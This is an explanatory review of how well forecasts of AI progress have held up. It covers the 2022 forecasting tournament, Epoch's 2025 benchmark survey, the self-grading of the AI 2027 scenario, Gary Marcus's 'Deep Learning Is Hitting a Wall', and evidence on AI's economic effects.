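### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest scored set of expert forecasts comes from a tournament held between June and October 2022. Its 169 participants were either experts in fields such as AI and climate or superforecasters. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions that had known answers by mid-2025. The table gives the probabilities each group assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions. QuALITY is a test of understanding long passages.

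| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

A forecast can be good even if it gave the actual score a low probability. Someone who divides the possible scores into ten equally likely ranges gives the correct range only 10%. Comparing the groups is more informative, since the domain experts gave each of the four results at least twice the probability that the superforecasters did. But similar language models produced all four results, so they amount to far fewer than four independent tests.

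The same superforecasters and domain experts were too optimistic about green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, so they were more accurate on AI but less accurate on green technology. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

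Individual forecasters did not beat two simple baselines, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The group's median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat the trend baseline either. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that changed slowly. Both conditions favour simple baselines, so the result doesn't show that a trend line would have predicted the MATH score.

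The participants also underestimated the inputs. According to Planned Obsolescence, both groups expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost only about $100 million to $180 million. Domain experts had started with much higher figures and lowered them after discussion. The State of AI Report, an annual review, predicted in 2023 that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model. Its editors graded that prediction a miss a year later, but say that spending has since passed that level. Some of the tournament's error on benchmarks may therefore have come from expecting too little spending, an input error that a conditional score would separate out.

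### Surveys and panels since 2025

Forecasters did better in a survey of predictions for the end of 2025. The table uses figures from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The starting scores include OpenAI's announced results for its o3 model.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
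| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The average error was 10 points, compared with 30 for a forecast of no change, which gives a skill score of about 0.67. Two forecasts were well below the actual results, one was too high and one was almost exact. On SWE-bench Verified alone, the forecast was only slightly better than assuming no change, with an error of 7 points against 9. The FrontierMath result, which was close to the forecast, also predates the correction of the benchmark's many faulty problems.

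A Forecasting Research Institute panel did worse at forecasting scores on a programming benchmark. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, its members forecast the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives the median expert's forecasts as 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then scored 33%, so the best score for 2026 will be at least that high. Epoch AI dates the Pro version of GPT-5.2 to 11 December, so GPT-5.2 models were coming out while the survey was still open.

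A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers and 14% means about two. Earlier leading models had each solved one problem, and three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2 added only two that no model had solved. A model with a 14% chance on each problem would get five or more right about one time in twenty, and a high score by chance is more likely when the forecast is for the best of many models. The median forecast was still too low under the question's own rule, but the error is weak evidence that the panel badly misjudged ability. The panel also disagreed widely, with a quarter of its superforecasters expecting at least 60% by 2030.

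In mid-January 2026, Cotra's median forecast was that METR's 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. She writes in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) that by early March this already seemed clearly too conservative. She may never learn how far off it was, because METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI companies automating their own research and reaching superintelligence within three years. Lifland and his co-authors included many dated predictions and later graded them. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) concludes that progress on the quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as in the scenario.

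That figure depends on how the graders combined the predictions. Averages over categories ranged from 58% to 66%. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gave 75%, and their median was 84%. These figures were higher partly because seven of the predictions concerned compute, which was mostly on pace. The graders, who were assessing their own predictions, preferred the lower category averages because they were mainly interested in what the compute would achieve.

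The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The graders put the actual record then at 74.5%, a gain of about a fifth of the predicted rise. The forecast does a little better when measured by time. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 85% in April 2026, a year after the scenario was published, rather than the predicted three or four months. An outside review, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), was more lenient. It treated August as the deadline and called a score of 82% in late September remarkably close, although the missing 3 points were nearly a quarter of the predicted rise.

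The graders found that progress on METR's time horizons ran at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from their 2025 model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had originally published, which contained an error. The 1.04 figure is useful for judging the model, but a score of the forecast should use the 0.66 figure because the original curve is what readers saw.

OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, ahead of the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion some months later than predicted. AI tools were estimated to have sped up AI research less than predicted. One of the graders explains in a reply on Second Thoughts that this shortfall mostly reflects a lower estimate of how much the tools helped at the start, rather than slower growth since then.

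In August 2026, the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) from the same project raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%, with 75% as the working figure. By then the forecasters had dropped some predictions, including those for benchmarks in mid-2025 and compute in late 2025. Dropping the SWE-bench miss would raise the average, while dropping compute, which had been mostly on pace, would lower it, so the change from 65% to 75% may not be due to acceleration alone.

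They say their largest error was about AI's public salience, because a survey they had chosen in advance showed no rise in public concern with AI. They now wonder whether they should have chosen another measure. The scenario also has China merging its AI projects in mid-2026, which seems not to have happened.

A scenario can differ from its authors' median forecast. *AI 2027* depicts a superhuman coder by March 2027, whereas Lifland's median at the time was 2030. The grades show that events have moved more slowly than the scenario, but they don't refute Lifland's later forecast.

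*Situational Awareness a two-year scorecard* (2026) found a mixed record for a similar forecast, a 2024 essay that expected AGI (artificial general intelligence) by 2027. It lists three major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The wrong one was that openly released models would fade.

### "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall"

The best-known claim of a plateau is *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), an essay by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus in the magazine Nautilus. He argued that there were "serious holes in the scaling argument", the first being that the measures that had improved with scale didn't capture what mattered. He has since described the essay in several ways, and its accuracy as a forecast is different under each description.

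| Reading | Evidence by 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Deep learning will soon stop improving | The best MATH score rose from about 7% to 50% less than four months later | Wrong |
| The scaling law will soon break down | Marin's loss forecast for its largest Delphi model was accurate to 0.2% | Not supported |
| Scaling language models alone will not produce AGI | Developers added reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and tools | Untested |
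| Progress will need symbolic tools as well | Leading agents run code and use other software | Largely right, on a broad definition |

The title suggests the first reading, and many of the essay's critics have judged it that way. Marcus (2026) rejects that reading in a post from May, saying that the essay was not about AI's upper limits and that its substance was "100% correct". He says he claimed only that pure scaling would not reach AGI and that developers would need to add symbolic methods. He described the essay similarly in an interview with Communications of the ACM. In *"Scale Is All You Need" is dead*, Marcus says his target is the belief that scaling alone would produce general intelligence.

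Marcus's article for Fortune (2025) is closer to the second reading. He writes that the power law seemed true for a while and that he "always knew it couldn't last forever". This is a claim about the curve itself, and if the curve broke, losses would be above forecast. Delphi is much smaller than the leading commercial models, so its accurate forecast doesn't rule out a break at a larger scale. But Marcus would need a comparable loss measurement from a larger model to show one.

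The claim about AGI has no date, and a model that falls short of AGI can't refute it. A strict test would require continuing to enlarge a language model without adding anything else. Developers stopped doing that, which is some evidence that they expected better returns from other methods. In *Five ways in which the last 3 months*, Marcus counts the need for new techniques as support for his essay. He also concedes that he did not anticipate Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web and writes reports.

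Marcus's strongest success is probably the forecast about tools, since language models in early 2022 mostly answered without them. He calls Claude Code, a programming agent, "neurosymbolic" because it uses code interpreters and runs inside ordinary software. By that standard, a language model with a calculator would also qualify. Before giving full credit, a scorer would need to know how readers understood the term in 2022 and whether they would have expected the neural network to remain the main component.

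### The reports of November 2024

In November 2024 several news organisations reported that leading laboratories were getting smaller gains than hoped from larger runs of pretraining, the initial training on text. Marcus took such reports as confirmation, and cited similar remarks by Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella, the investor Marc Andreessen and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI.

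Scaling laws predict diminishing returns in loss, so smaller gains alone don't show that a scaling law has failed. To show that, the laboratories would have had to publish a forecast loss and a higher measured loss, and none did. They could also have been disappointed because lower loss improved useful abilities less than they expected, or because they had hoped for more than any scaling curve predicted.

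Developers' later actions fit a narrow version of the slowdown reports. The AI Futures Project estimated in early 2026 that no leading company had completed a training run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, though it stressed that it was very unsure. Outsiders also guess that GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 share one pretrained model. Companies may have paused scaling up pretraining because the returns were poor, or because reinforcement learning offered better returns for the same money.

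Predictions that AI as a whole was about to level off were wrong. The record score on Epoch AI's capabilities index rose from 144.6 in March 2025 to 158.6 in March 2026, with GPT-5 reaching 150 in August 2025. Epoch classes the record-holders in between as reasoning models, so their scores are evidence against a general plateau but don't show whether pretraining alone had stalled.

### Forecasts that are not yet due

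The philosopher Toby Ord said in a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his work on AI and compute that he expected "appreciable slowing" from 2027. It is too early to score this forecast, and scoring it will require a numerical threshold for "appreciable". For example, a scorer could commit now to counting the forecast as correct if Epoch's index gains fewer than 7 points a year, half the recent rate, in 2027 and 2028.

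The scorer should also record compute growth. The AI Futures Project expects this growth to slow too, despite forecasting fast progress overall, so if the index and compute growth both slowed, that alone would not favour Ord's view over the project's. Since August 2026, the project has assumed in its forecasts that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Earlier documents implied that the forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns, such as government intervention, although some forecasters had assumed there would be none. If governments or companies slow development, the new forecasts will be untested.

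Some slower forecasts also cannot be judged yet. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the panel's median expert puts AGI at 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and domain experts a 9% chance, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists.

### From benchmarks to the economy

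Experts have underestimated some kinds of AI progress and overestimated others. In 2016, Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group, asked machine-learning experts when AI would reach various milestones. According to Planned Obsolescence, their forecasts were reasonably well calibrated overall, though language and programming advanced faster than they expected, and robotics and game-playing more slowly. In a second survey in mid-2022, experts predicted that some tasks, such as writing a school history essay, were years away, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do them within months.

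The largest surprises came in the area that includes MATH and MMLU, tests designed to be hard for the models of the time, which left scores a lot of room to rise. A forecaster who corrected for the misses of 2022 by expecting faster progress everywhere would have made worse predictions about robotics.

Models can also become able to do a task long before people change how they work. Marcus opened his 2022 essay with Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 advice to "stop training radiologists now". Hinton predicted that deep learning would read scans better than radiologists within five years. Six years later, radiologists still had their jobs. The number of radiologists depends on regulation, liability and the rest of their work, as well as on whether models read scans better than they do.

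The economic evidence so far is mixed. Respondents to the survey about 2025 underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two, a larger miss than on most benchmarks. Yet a randomised trial by METR found that experienced programmers took longer with early-2025 AI tools than without them. A later METR study found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR thought was an underestimate because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff, surveyed in April 2026, estimated a fourfold speed-up for themselves. Productivity forecasts are hard to score while the measurements differ this much.

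We can't use forecasters' accuracy on near-term questions to decide whom to trust about the more distant future either. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the tournament's 38 resolved questions and their beliefs about the risk of human extinction or other catastrophes by 2100.
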